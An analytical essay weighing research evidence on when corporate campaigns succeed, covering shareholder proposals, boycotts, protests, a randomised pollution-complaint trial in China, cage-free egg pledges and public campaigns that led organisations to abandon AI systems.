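Both comparison periods are defensible. A campaign after the meeting is a natural benchmark because it can't have affected the vote. But the estimate grows fivefold or more depending on the sample and benchmark, so it gives only a rough idea of the true effect. In both versions, campaigns before the meeting help, including those six months ahead. Fioretti and colleagues presented the study in September 2026 with the later version's abstract, in which they write that early campaigns "significantly increase" success but give no figure.

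### Why 15 points is probably too high

The regression behind the 15 points has no NGO-by-year effect, so it doesn't compare early and late campaigns by the same NGO. Fioretti and colleagues also find that experienced NGOs tend to campaign earlier. If experienced NGOs are also better at choosing winnable proposals, early campaigns would look effective even if the date made no difference.

The average benefit disappears in other regressions in the paper that include that effect. These regressions test whether a proposal did better if an NGO had campaigned on the same topic in the eight months before the meeting. One estimate is a fall of 2.2 points with a standard error of 3.0, so the plausible range runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of nearly 4. Across seven such regressions in the main text, the estimates lie between −2.5 and +0.2 points.

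The two sets of results can both be true, but only just. If campaigns were spread evenly over the eight months, and raised the success rate by 15 points in two of those months and not at all in the other six, the average gain would be just under 4 points, at the top of the plausible range. A gain of more than 15 points in those two months would be hard to reconcile with that range, and a smaller one would fit better.

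The effect also appears only in certain months, which is odd. Campaigns held six or two months before the vote help, but those in between have no clear effect on success. Fioretti and colleagues suggest that the earlier peak comes from bargaining and the later one from a final push for votes. That is possible, but a final push should then increase votes when the campaign is two months before the vote, and they find the increase at three months. For each outcome, they estimate effects for eight separate periods. If the estimates were independent and timing had no effect, at least one of the eight would look significant at the 5% level about a third of the time.

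Some details of the paper don't match. A later passage on the voting result puts the increase one month before the AGM instead of three. The paper also reports 4,779 proposals for the success estimate, more than the 4,477 in the whole dataset. Some proposals may appear more than once because they match several campaigns, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. These inconsistencies may be left over from earlier drafts, but they still make it risky to plan a campaign around a particular month.

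### A fashion index with a fixed date

An NGO may time its campaign for a date when it expects to win. To get around this, Fioretti and colleagues looked for a campaign whose date had nothing to do with any company's affairs. Fashion Revolution, a group that campaigns for better conditions in clothing supply chains, publishes a Fashion Transparency Index that grades brands on what they disclose. From 2016 to 2019 it released the index on 23 or 24 April, to mark the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh on 24 April 2013. Some of the 97 listed companies in the index held their annual general meetings soon after that date, and others had already held theirs.

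This is a clever test because the index's release date was set by an anniversary, not chosen to suit shareholder votes. When the index came out before a company's annual general meeting, proposals on the issues it covered were 7 percentage points more likely to succeed, and those that went to a vote received about 8 percentage points more support.

The comparison covers only 40 proposals at 23 companies. If the proposals were split evenly between the two groups, 7 points would amount to one or two proposals, and one sponsor's decision to withdraw could account for most of the difference. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about half the 15-point figure and can't confirm it.

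The two groups of companies might also differ in ways that affect voting. Fioretti and colleagues found no significant differences in size, region or first index score, but with about 90 observations, their check could easily miss a real difference. For instance, European companies were 16 percentage points less likely to have the index appear before their AGM, with a standard error of 12.5.

The index also appeared to improve companies' behaviour by its own measure. When it came out two months before a company's AGM, the company's score rose by roughly 10 points over the following year. But the score measures disclosure, and a brand can publish a list of its factories without raising wages. The organisation that graded the companies was also campaigning, and companies know which documents to publish to improve their scores.

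### Companies with large shareholders

Campaigns seem to work less well where a few large investors hold much of the stock. The effect of a related campaign on a proposal's success falls by about 8 points with each increase in ownership concentration of, apparently, one standard deviation. Fioretti and colleagues get similar figures with three measures of concentration.

This fits their view that NGOs help scattered shareholders act together, since an investor that owns 8% of the company needs less of this help and may have its own staff to study the proposal.

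Only the filing results support the idea that campaigns work best at a middling level of concentration. When the researchers divided companies into thirds by concentration, AGM campaigns raised the number of related proposals a year later by 1.6 to 3.3 points in the middle third, depending on the measure. But on the measure that gives 1.6, the estimate for the most concentrated third is 1.7, and it isn't statistically significant only because it is less precise. The effect on the success of proposals declines as concentration rises.

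The ownership data come from reports that large institutional investors file with the SEC, so they might not include a founder who personally controls most of the votes. A campaign aimed at small shareholders would have even less chance at a company with such a founder.

### Do the companies change?

Proposals are meant to change how companies behave, so Fioretti and colleagues also look at environmental and social scores from MSCI, which rates companies for investors. When established groups campaigned three to six months before the AGM, scores rose by about 2% over the following year, or roughly 0.1 points for the average company, which scored about 5 out of 10. Campaigns by established groups in the month of the AGM had no significant effect.

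For new groups the pattern was almost the reverse. Their campaigns were followed by an improvement only when they took place close to the AGM, and that result is significant only at the looser 10% level. Their earlier campaigns may even have been followed by lower scores. Executives may ignore an unfamiliar group in January but take it more seriously when the meeting is a few weeks away. These results are a reason not to advise every group to start early.

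A small rise in a company's rating may not mean that it does less harm, because ratings depend partly on what companies disclose and promise. Fioretti and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Larger US groups also tended to target companies when their environmental scores were unusually low, and low scores often recover without a campaign. The researchers compare campaigns within the same company and year, which should remove some of this recovery but perhaps not all.

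Emissions are a more objective measure, but companies can shift those too. Altiorem's *The value of NGO activism*, a summary of research on NGOs that accuse companies of exaggerating their environmental or social record, reports that firms cut their direct emissions after climate-related accusations, often by shifting them to suppliers. When they do this, total emissions may not fall.

Companies might also respond to campaigns by making public statements. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 9,917 occasions on which large US companies took sides on issues such as climate change, race or abortion. Across 899 Sigwatch campaigns against 357 companies between 2011 and 2023, they found no increase in such statements after a company became a target. Companies did make more statements in months when news coverage of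 an issue or searches for it peaked, but the increase faded afterwards.

This result is evidence against the idea that an NGO can easily embarrass a company into taking a public stand. General interest in the issue seems to matter more than whether anyone has singled out the company. The result is still consistent with campaigns winning concessions, because a company can change a purchasing policy without announcing a position on climate change, and may prefer to do so quietly.

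### What a withdrawn proposal is worth

Most of the measured success probably consists of withdrawals, so its significance depends largely on what companies give in return for them. *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* describes managers negotiating privately with sponsors to keep proposals off the ballot, partly to protect their own power and reputation, and rightly concludes that researchers should count the results. Managers may also settle the strongest proposals and let the weakest go to a vote, in which case counting only votes would understate shareholders' influence.

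Of the nearly 2,700 climate proposals filed at US companies since 2009, sponsors have withdrawn more than a third in return for a commitment from the company, according to *From Commitment to Implementation* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental issues, followed up on 66 climate commitments that companies made after shareholders filed proposals in 2021. Within three years, companies had fully or mostly carried out 73% of them and partly carried out 23%, as Trellis reported in *2024 proxy season brings some strong commitments for climate action*. This is a higher rate than one might expect for promises made to get a proposal withdrawn.

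However, the assessments came mainly from the shareholders who had filed the proposals. They know the details, but they have a reason to believe that their deals were worthwhile. Companies are also most likely to promise what they already meant to do. If an airline had planned to publish an emissions target in the autumn and a shareholder obtained that promise in March, the commitment would be fully implemented even though the shareholder had not changed the airline's plans.

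Ceres also looked at 18 proposals that won majority votes in 2021. Companies had fully or mostly implemented 61% of them and partly implemented another 33%, although such votes are usually only advisory. The gap between 61% for votes and 73% for negotiation is weak evidence that negotiation works better, since two more fully or mostly implemented proposals among the 18 would have closed it.

The Ceres figures suggest that boards rarely ignore a majority vote, even when they are free to, but the figures don't show that the votes caused the changes. Proposals that win majorities often ask for something modest that investors already want, and the company might have agreed to it before long anyway. A better test would compare proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, because the companies in the two groups should be similar. But with average support at 24%, few environmental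 and social proposals come close enough to 50% for this.

### From one year's vote to the next year's settlement

A losing vote can still help a campaigner the following year. *An analysis of withdrawn shareholder proposals* looks at trade unions that filed a proposal one year and withdrew it the next, and argues that they withdrew because the company had settled with them. Unions were more likely to withdraw proposals that had attracted more support in the first year, and proposals at companies that had performed badly or had relatively independent boards.

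Even a vote that doesn't oblige the company to do anything shows the board how many investors care about an issue, which directors can only guess before the first vote. If 35% support the proposal, the directors know that a slightly milder version might pass next year, so settling becomes more attractive. If only 5% support it, they know they can wait.

An AGM campaign may therefore influence a company indirectly. A protest on the day may persuade a shareholder to file a proposal for the next meeting. Campaigning in the months before that meeting may raise support for the proposal or lead to a settlement, and a proposal that loses with substantial support gives its sponsor bargaining power the following year. There is some evidence for each step, but none of these studies followed the same campaigns through the whole sequence. The evidence is weakest for the first step, at least for new groups,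 whose AGM campaigns didn't significantly increase filings.

Experience may help more generally. In the data of Fioretti and colleagues, a related campaign added about 3 more points to a proposal's support for each additional standard deviation of past campaigning by the group behind the campaign. They attribute this mainly to past AGM campaigns, which they think build a reputation. But the estimates for past AGM campaigns (3.5 points) and other campaigns (2.6 points) are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard error of 1.7, so the amount of past campaigning may matter more than the kind.

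They also find that groups campaign progressively earlier as they gain experience, and that only the NGOs with the most Google searches tend to campaign several months ahead. This is consistent with groups turning attention into influence over time, but also with the groups that last being better organised from the start. Most NGOs ran only one recorded campaign, so the later campaigns come from the minority that ran more than one.

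Bargaining conditions have worsened since 2021, when the study's data end. Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low* (2024) cites figures on environmental, social and governance proposals from the Sustainable Investments Institute, a US nonprofit. Average support fell from a record 33% in 2021 to 19% in 2024. The share of proposals that sponsors withdrew or that otherwise never reached a vote was 44% in each year from 2020 to 2022, but fell to 29% in 2024.

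PRI, an international network of investors that promotes responsible investment, lists possible reasons for the fall in support, including more demanding proposals, new regulation and the political climate. It recommends withdrawing proposals as an effective alternative to a vote, but withdrawals have declined along with support, as might be expected. Sponsors often say that strong votes in earlier years, or at similar companies, help them get commitments. A company that expects a proposal to receive 10% of the vote has little reason to offer the sponsor anything to withdraw it, however early the campaign begins.

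## Does one well-timed protest work, or only sustained pressure?

Unlike a shareholder vote, a boycott or street protest can begin in any week, and the company can give in at any time, so there is no published deadline for judging whether it came early or late. Researchers have mostly measured press coverage, share prices or how often activists challenged the same company, and very few have compared one date with another. Their results favour sustained pressure, or at least pressure that stays in the news.

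### Boycotts that stay in the news

About a quarter of the boycotts that reach the national press win a concession. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) reports a rate of 25% for US boycotts that major newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) reports that 22.4% of 210 boycotts of large US companies between 1993 and 2009 ended in a concession. Neither count includes boycotts that got no press coverage. Those probably fail more often, so a little-known group's chance of winning a concession is probably lower than one in four.

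Companies conceded more often when a boycott got a great deal of media coverage. This result concerns attention rather than duration, although a boycott that goes on for months gives reporters more occasions to write about it. Coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently fallen, so timing matters too, but campaigners can't schedule such a fall. A group can have a demand and supporters ready and act when it happens, much as Kingdon's advocates prepare a solution and wait for a problem.

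Most boycotts get little national press coverage after they are announced, whatever their organisers planned. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) followed 133 boycotts aimed at 189 companies and counted articles in five national newspapers for six months or until the company conceded. Excluding reports of the announcement itself, the average was 0.59 articles per company and the maximum was six, so at least two companies in five had no follow-up story.

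Boycotts by large, established organisations got more than ten times the follow-up coverage of boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity's endorsement roughly quadrupled coverage. A public demonstration roughly doubled it, after King controlled for the type of company targeted. So a single event can help a boycott stay in the news, but it helps most when someone remains available to reporters afterwards.

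Allies seem to matter as well. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) compared corporate campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions behind an outcome rather than the average effect of each condition. Far-reaching protests helped activists when the target was highly visible, and when the protests coincided with supportive government action or heavy press scrutiny. These conditions describe a campaign's surroundings rather than its date or length, but by the same logic, a protest held while a regulator is investigating the company might achieve more than one held on the day of a product launch.

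### What share prices show

Finance researchers measure investors' reaction to an event by the abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that its usual relationship to the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1% on the day of a boycott, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share rises only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%.

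That is about the average reaction to a boycott. In King's 2011 data, targets' share prices fell by just under 0.5% over the day of the announcement and the day after. For a company worth $20 billion, this is a loss of around $90 million, which would get an executive's attention, but a share can easily fall further on an ordinary bad morning.

Later coverage did more damage as articles built up. On each new day of reporting, the share return was about 0.7 percentage points lower for every article that had already appeared. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) overstates this as an average fall of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. King estimates that an additional day of coverage typically went with a 0.37% rise, and that the falls came only after articles had accumulated. Going from the average number of past articles to the highest lowered the share price by about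 2.8%.

The number of days since the announcement made no detectable difference once King had allowed for past coverage. A long boycott that goes unnoticed doesn't seem to worry investors. The result about accumulated coverage may partly reflect the reverse effect, since reporters are more likely to keep writing about a boycott if the company's troubles are getting worse.

Share prices also fall around protests. For 342 protests against listed US companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, the abnormal return averaged −1.03% over a 26-day period. The average shrinks to only −0.40% without the 68 cases in which something else happened in those weeks, such as an earnings announcement or a takeover. The period begins 20 days before the protest because news of a protest often gets out beforehand, so the average can't separate investors' reaction to the day itself from their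 reaction to the build-up.

Returns were four to six points lower when the protest concerned workers or consumers, and each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further drop of 0.1 points. Protests that lasted more than one day did about 3.8 points worse than one-day protests. Direct measures of duration are rare in this research, but only 9% of the protests lasted that long. Neither crowd size nor the number of sponsoring organisations made a clear difference.

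However, a protest that lowers a company's share price doesn't necessarily change its decision. In King's 2011 data, companies whose share price fell on announcement were more likely to concede, but that link disappeared once he controlled for press coverage. Executives may fear damage to the company's image more than losses to shareholders, or press coverage may reflect the other strengths of a campaign.

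Campaigners who mainly want to worry investors can use lawsuits and proxy votes instead of protests. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) found that lawsuits and proxy votes got little media coverage but were associated with investors seeing the company as risky, while protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention. Repeated challenges may add to that perception of risk. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, Vasi and King found that companies facing many challenges from environmental activists received worse environmental risk ratings, which hurt their financial performance.

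### Waiting for attention to pass

A company that expects the public to lose interest has a good reason to do nothing. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many American drivers stopped buying BP petrol. Research described in the magazine Resources measured this boycott by the fall in BP's market share across 257 US counties. The boycott grew as more oil leaked and news coverage increased, and it faded quickly once the leak stopped. A campaign that depended on these drivers would have had a few months at most to work.

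King has become more doubtful about boycotts. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might now do better to "wait it out", because activists on both political sides target so many of them that the public can't keep track. If he is right, boycotts now succeed less often than the one-in-four rate of the 1990s and 2000s.

Companies can also improve their image without granting the protesters' demand. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) showed that boycotted companies increase their socially responsible activity to counter the threat to their image. A clothing company accused of using sweatshops might give more to schools. A campaigner who counts any good deed after a protest as a success will overestimate what the protest achieved.

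### Companies that activists keep targeting

Even if one boycott usually fails, a series of them might change how a company treats the next group of activists. McDonnell and colleagues tested this by counting the boycotts and shareholder proposals that 300 large US companies faced each year between 1993 and 2009. Companies that faced more of them were more likely to publish their first social responsibility report the following year, or to set up a board committee on the subject. Shareholder proposals mainly predicted the reports, while boycotts mainly predicted the committees.

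McDonnell and colleagues regard both steps as defensive. To find out whether they also made companies easier to deal with, they scored each company's response to shareholder proposals on social issues. Let P be the number the company settled, N the number it asked the SEC for permission to exclude, and V the total. If P is larger than N,

receptivity = (P² − PN) / V².

If N is larger, the numerator becomes PN − N². If P and N are equal, the score is zero. The scale runs from −1, for a company that contests everything, to 1, for one that settles everything. A company that settles three of four proposals and contests the other scores (9 − 3)/16, or about 0.38.

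The researchers then paired companies that had taken one of the steps, 121 cases in all, with companies that had seemed equally likely to take it but hadn't. Those that took it became more receptive than their pairs, and the difference was still there four years later. Part of the difference arose because the paired companies became less receptive, so some of the companies that took a step may have only stayed as receptive as before.

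This is good evidence that repeated challenges matter, but it isn't evidence for long campaigns by one group, because two proposals from unconnected shareholders count the same as two from a single shareholder. The proposals are also counted by year, so the data can't show whether some months are better than others for a challenge. The companies seem to have become more willing to negotiate, but their ratings for social responsibility didn't improve after they took these steps.

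McDonnell and colleagues use the example of Nike. For more than two decades, activists accused the company of relying on sweatshop labour, and it resisted. In the late 1990s, students protested at over 40 universities that had contracts with Nike. The company adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999, and in 2001 it began publishing a social responsibility report and created a board committee. It is hard to credit any one protest with these changes, but the student protests, which threatened actual contracts, may have had most of the effect and the earlier decades of activism rather little.

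### Which moves come first

Campaigners say they rarely begin with a protest. For *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, Woods (2019) interviewed people from 21 activist organisations and examined 60 of their campaigns against 48 companies. Nineteen of the 21 said their organisation wanted to talk to a company before going public. Only a few said that companies agreed to meet, and serious talks rarely started until the campaign was public.

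Woods found the organisations mainly by searching online for activists together with words such as "boycott" and "protest". A demand that a company met quietly, as Lowe's did, was less likely to turn up, so private requests are probably more effective than they look in the study.

When a company doesn't respond, the groups usually escalate in a similar order. They start with reports, petitions, emails and social media, then move on to leaflets and advertising, and then to protests and delivering petitions. Some groups go on to civil disobedience, such as blockades, and some turn to lawsuits or legislation. A campaigner from the animal rights group PETA told Woods that "you don't want to go all out in your first couple of steps", because an early settlement is unlikely and the group needs something left to threaten.

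The order in which campaigners make their arguments also seems to matter. Colorado State University summarises research by Waldron, Navis, Karam and Markman on campaigns by groups such as Greenpeace and PETA against companies including Home Depot and McDonald's. Successful campaigners tended to start by arguing that a practice common across the industry was no longer acceptable. They then turned to the individual company, accusing it of hypocrisy, pointing to the commercial benefits of changing and praising companies that already had. Finally, they concentrated on the accusations. Campaigns that kept changing their message tended to fail, as did those that were very aggressive or very passive.

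These phases have an order but no set length, so a campaigner can't use them to decide whether to allow three weeks or three years. The researchers also knew how each campaign had ended. A campaign that collapses early never reaches the final phase, so completing every phase may partly show that a campaign survived rather than explain why it succeeded. Failed campaigns are also hard to study because activists tend to leave them out of their own histories.

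Waldron and colleagues also found that companies that had dealt with activists before, and had already adapted their practices, were harder to persuade. This seems to contradict McDonnell and colleagues. Both could be right if experienced companies readily grant the easy requests that shareholder proposals usually make, such as publishing a report, and resist the harder ones that remain.

### Disruption and evidence

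A nine-month campaign against the clothing manufacturer Russell Athletic shows how different methods can work at different stages. Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after its 1,300 workers tried to unionise. In 2009 United Students Against Sweatshops, a US student group, tried to make Russell reopen the factory by pressing its largest customers, the universities that bought its clothes, to drop the company. More than 75 major universities pledged to do so, and Russell gave in.

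Briscoe, Gupta and Anner interviewed activists and administrators to find out why so many universities had joined without facing protests. The students had begun with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the universities they targeted. Administrators elsewhere were unimpressed and said nobody should give in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to some campuses to describe how Russell had treated them, which persuaded both targeted and untargeted universities.

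The order of events makes this hard to interpret. By the time the workers toured, several universities had already dropped Russell, and the protests had made the dispute familiar. The same tour might have drawn small audiences at the start. Briscoe and colleagues accept that early disruption can prepare the way for evidence, so their results support protest followed by evidence more than they support giving up protest. The evidence-based approach could also spread among dozens of separate decision-makers, which isn't possible for a group trying to influence one company's executives.

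### A randomised trial in China

In all these studies, activists chose their targets and methods, so the successful campaigns may have targeted companies that were already about to change. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by choosing targets and methods at random. China publishes hourly emissions data from 24,620 major industrial plants, which produce more than 75% of its industrial emissions. In 2019, over a third of the monitored companies broke pollution limits.

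The researchers randomly assigned the companies to groups, then checked each day for eight months which plants had exceeded a limit the day before. When a company in one of the private groups broke a limit, volunteers complained to the regulator or the company where nobody else could see. For companies in the public group, the volunteers complained to the regulator on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. The control group received no complaints from the experiment. The volunteers responded to nearly 3,000 violations.

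Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60% compared with the control group, while private complaints with nearly the same wording reduced them by about 25%. The public complaints also lowered sulphur dioxide concentrations in emissions by 12.2%. Because the complaints were assigned at random, the choice of target can't easily explain these differences.

The team also made some complaints look more popular by adding ten likes and ten shares to Weibo posts that normally got fewer than one of either. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Publicity therefore worked at least partly by moving an official who could punish the company. The team found no sign that regulators neglected other plants to make time for this. Pollution from untargeted companies didn't rise in cities where the researchers had targeted a larger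 share of companies.

The trial provides much stronger evidence of cause than the boycott studies, but its setting was very different from a campaign over a single decision. The pollution limits were already law, the violations were on record and the regulator could impose a fine. A plant that ignored one complaint could pollute less the following week, whereas a company may decide only once whether to launch a product. Buntaine and colleagues randomised the form of the complaint but not its date or the length of the campaign, so the trial can't show whether one well-timed complaint works better than several.

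### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups routinely follow many of these steps. In a typical cage-free egg campaign, a group privately asks a supermarket or restaurant chain to stop buying eggs from caged hens and sets a deadline for a reply. If the company refuses, the group goes public and escalates from petitions to protests until the company pledges to switch by a certain year. The group then checks whether the company is on track to meet its pledge, and can restart the campaign if it isn't.

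Campaigners set the first date in this sequence, and the second is the deadline in the pledge, so neither comes from the company's calendar. A distant deadline makes conceding cheaper because suppliers have time to build new barns, but it also leaves years in which the company may neglect its pledge. McDonald's announced in September 2015 that it would switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and reported in early 2024 that it had done so in the United States.

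One very visible company keeping its pledge is weak evidence about whether others will keep theirs. A ten-year pledge also has more time to fail than the climate commitments that Ceres checked after three years. But egg pledges are easier to check than many other promises, because a company can report what share of its eggs came from cage-free farms, while there is no such figure for a promise to "take safety seriously".

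Sustained pressure suits demands about which eggs a restaurant chain buys, because the chain makes that decision repeatedly. If it refuses in March, the campaign can press it again when it orders more eggs in April.

### What one day can win

Single events sometimes get results quickly. In one of the campaigns Woods examined, the gun control group Moms Demand Action posted a petition aimed at the restaurant chain Chipotle. The petition collected more than 10,000 signatures and drew a response within 24 hours. In May 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition began a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority-owned businesses.

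In both cases the immediate response cost the company little, since replying to a petition is nearly free and an advertiser can replace one advertisement with another. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, even a modest threat is enough when conceding costs little. Toyota's extra spending suggests that a short campaign can occasionally win more than its organizers asked for, although the company may already have planned to spend the money.

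A company's sudden response may also come at the end of a long campaign. A coalition of health groups campaigned for years against chemicals in Johnson & Johnson's baby products. One of the campaigners told Woods that the company responded to the coalition within an hour of a call from an Associated Press reporter about the coalition's report. The call mattered, but a new group would have had no report for the reporter to ask about.

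The evidence suggests that groups are more likely to win costly changes if they can keep a demand in the news, add pressure in stages and check what the company does afterwards. Almost none of these studies examined whether such groups also benefit from choosing their dates well, so they don't rule it out. Sustained pressure can sometimes make up for a late start. Russell Athletic had already closed its factory when the students began their campaign, but it gave in because the universities could keep refusing to buy its clothes.

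## Are AI systems easier to stop before release or after it?

Most of the AI systems that organisations are known to have abandoned were already in use. This doesn't mean campaigners should wait for the launch, because researchers find these cases mostly in public reports, which rarely include systems that a company quietly drops during development. Nobody seems to have measured whether pressure succeeds more often before release or after it. The known cases are more useful for working out which conditions help a campaign, and they include two products that large companies held back between announcement and launch.

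### Three collections of cases

Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for examples in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 had a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" in the field that describes the organisation's response. They removed cases that didn't involve AI, and cases in which the organisation had only altered the system or had later brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the organisation abandoned the system after putting it into use.

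Feedback from stakeholders contributed to 48 of the 91 decisions (45 according to the paper's summary table). This category is broader than corporate campaigns and includes anger from users on social media, criticism from privacy and civil rights groups, and investigative journalism.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned. Only one was reportedly abandoned at deployment, two at "model retraining", which could mean that the system was already running, and nine at earlier stages. The reasons for abandoning the systems also differed.

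| Reason that contributed to abandonment | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 6 |
| Law and regulation | 38 | 1 |
| Technical problems, such as poor data or performance | 26 | 11 |
| Lack of money, expertise or computing power | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 | 8 |

The survey is far too small to estimate how often companies abandon systems early. It also doesn't show that early campaigns work. Few campaigners would have heard of some of the systems, such as a tool for summarising software engineers' notifications and a model for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users. Half of the 12 cases involved stakeholder feedback, but the stakeholders could be colleagues or customers trying out a prototype.

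*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) traces 40 cases in which critics called for an organisation to abandon an algorithm. Organisations did so in 24 of them, again mostly after deployment. The researchers divide the process into six phases. First, the public learns that a system exists or that it does harm (discovery). Critics then gather evidence (diagnosis), spread the word (dissemination) and argue with the system's owner (dialogue). The owner decides whether to abandon the system (decision). If it does, it winds the system down and may also make amends (death). Phases can repeat, and some cases skip one.

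People can't campaign against an AI system they don't know about, so the timing of a campaign depends most on when they discover the system. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began testing software to predict where crimes would occur. The public found out in October 2018, when researchers published a paper about it. Students organised a petition in June 2020, and the city then said the trial had ended.

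Missouri, by contrast, published its plan for an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care before using it. Legal aid groups and outside researchers worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients and found that many would lose their care. Johnson and colleagues cite this as a case where public notice let critics stop a system before it did harm. But according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), Missouri only delayed the algorithm and had switched to it by October 2024, although people have lost less coverage than the early projections suggested. The critics seem to have won a delay and probably a better algorithm.

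Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes, including many that ended in failure. They took some of their cases from the 2024 collection, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no cases.

### The missing denominator

The 85% figure is the share of known abandonments that came after deployment, but a campaigner choosing when to act needs to know how often organisations abandoned systems that were challenged before deployment and how often they abandoned those challenged afterwards.

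The 91 cases are consistent with either answer. About 85% of them, or 77, came after deployment. Suppose that the other 14 all came before it, and that outside pressure caused all 91. If campaigners had challenged 28 systems before deployment and 770 after it, they would have succeeded 50% of the time before and 10% of the time after. If they had challenged 140 before and 154 after, they would have succeeded 10% of the time before and 50% of the time after. Nobody has counted the challenges, so we don't know which scenario is closer to the truth.

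A proper count would have to include failed campaigns and systems that companies dropped without telling anyone. It would also have to allow for how long outsiders can put pressure on a system before and after its launch. If outsiders know about a typical system for three months before launch and 17 months afterwards, and pressure is equally likely to end it in any month, about 85% of abandonments would come after launch, because 17 of the 20 months do.

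Johnson and colleagues' collection includes failures, but its 24 successes in 40 cases can't be used as an overall success rate for campaigns either. They picked cases to cover different fields, and they needed enough public documents to build a timeline.

Chappidi and Singh's study also leaves out partial victories. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product after criticism. Chappidi and Singh excluded this case because the rest of the product survived. That is reasonable in a study of abandonment, but the campaigners presumably regarded the removal as a win.

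The published reasons are also unreliable. Researchers at Stanford took down a language model called Alpaca after critics complained that it produced misinformation, yet the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. An incident database can show that criticism came before a decision, but it usually can't show why people made that decision.

Even if late campaigns succeeded more often, each success might achieve less. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that abandoned a system after using it didn't review its past decisions. As far as they could tell, employers didn't reconsider applications an algorithm had rejected, and child welfare agencies didn't reopen closed investigations.

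### What the quick successes had in common

Pi and colleagues identify several conditions that helped people who challenged an AI system, including visible harm and somebody clearly responsible for it. The organisation was more likely to give way if it had a cheap alternative, and more likely to keep its word if a court or regulator could force it to. Allies and publicity added pressure, as did framing the complaint so that the organisation couldn't answer it with technical arguments. The researchers argue that one condition can't make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition may fail if the organisation has no workable substitute for its system.

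Some disputes ended especially fast. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British students' A-level grades, which decide who gets into university. Within days the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. That December, Stanford's hospital system allocated its first COVID-19 vaccines with an algorithm that left out most of the junior doctors who were treating patients. The doctors protested, and within days managers took over the allocation.

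The other two were chatbots. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, recommended counting calories and losing weight. A vice-president of the association accused her of lying, but two days after the post the association announced it would shut Tessa down. In South Korea, the company Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda about 20 days after launch, when users complained of hateful messages.

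In all four cases people could point to a particular grade, vaccine list or message, and everyone knew who had the power to fix it. It was also easy to go back to the old method or switch off a free-standing chatbot. Johnson and colleagues likewise noticed that organisations abandoned stand-alone products much more easily than algorithms that other parts of a bureaucracy depended on.

When there is no cheap alternative to a system, people who are right about its harm can still wait years for it to be replaced. In 2012 people with disabilities sued Idaho over a formula that set their care budgets. The state said the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent 2,000 hours reaching a 2017 settlement that required the state to replace it. In March 2025 a court found the state in contempt because it still hadn't finished doing so.

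Two disputes over data show how much enforcement matters. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors at least $1.5 billion and destroy its datasets of pirated books, because a US court could have imposed damages. European regulators have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI about €96 million, but it has avoided paying most of that by arguing that they have no jurisdiction over an American company with no European office.

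These conditions are plausible, but the researchers identified them knowing how each dispute had ended, and an alternative can look easy to adopt once somebody has adopted it. The British prime minister called the A-level algorithm "robust" and "dependable" shortly before his government gave it up, so a campaigner at the time might have concluded that the government would never back down.

### Harms that had not happened yet

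Before a release, campaigners usually have to argue from harm that people expect but can't yet show. Pi and colleagues contrast the four quick disputes with three in which campaigners had allies and publicity but didn't get what they asked for: São Paulo's plan for facial recognition on its metro, Google's Nimbus cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause. In their view, the obstacles were that the harm was still in the future and that the demand went against something the organisation cared about deeply.

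Both obstacles were present in all three cases, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. In São Paulo, a judge suspended the system in 2022, but a higher court then allowed it on public security grounds. The authorities also argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it, because they had already invested in it. That argument is about the cost of conceding and has little to do with whether the harm had happened.

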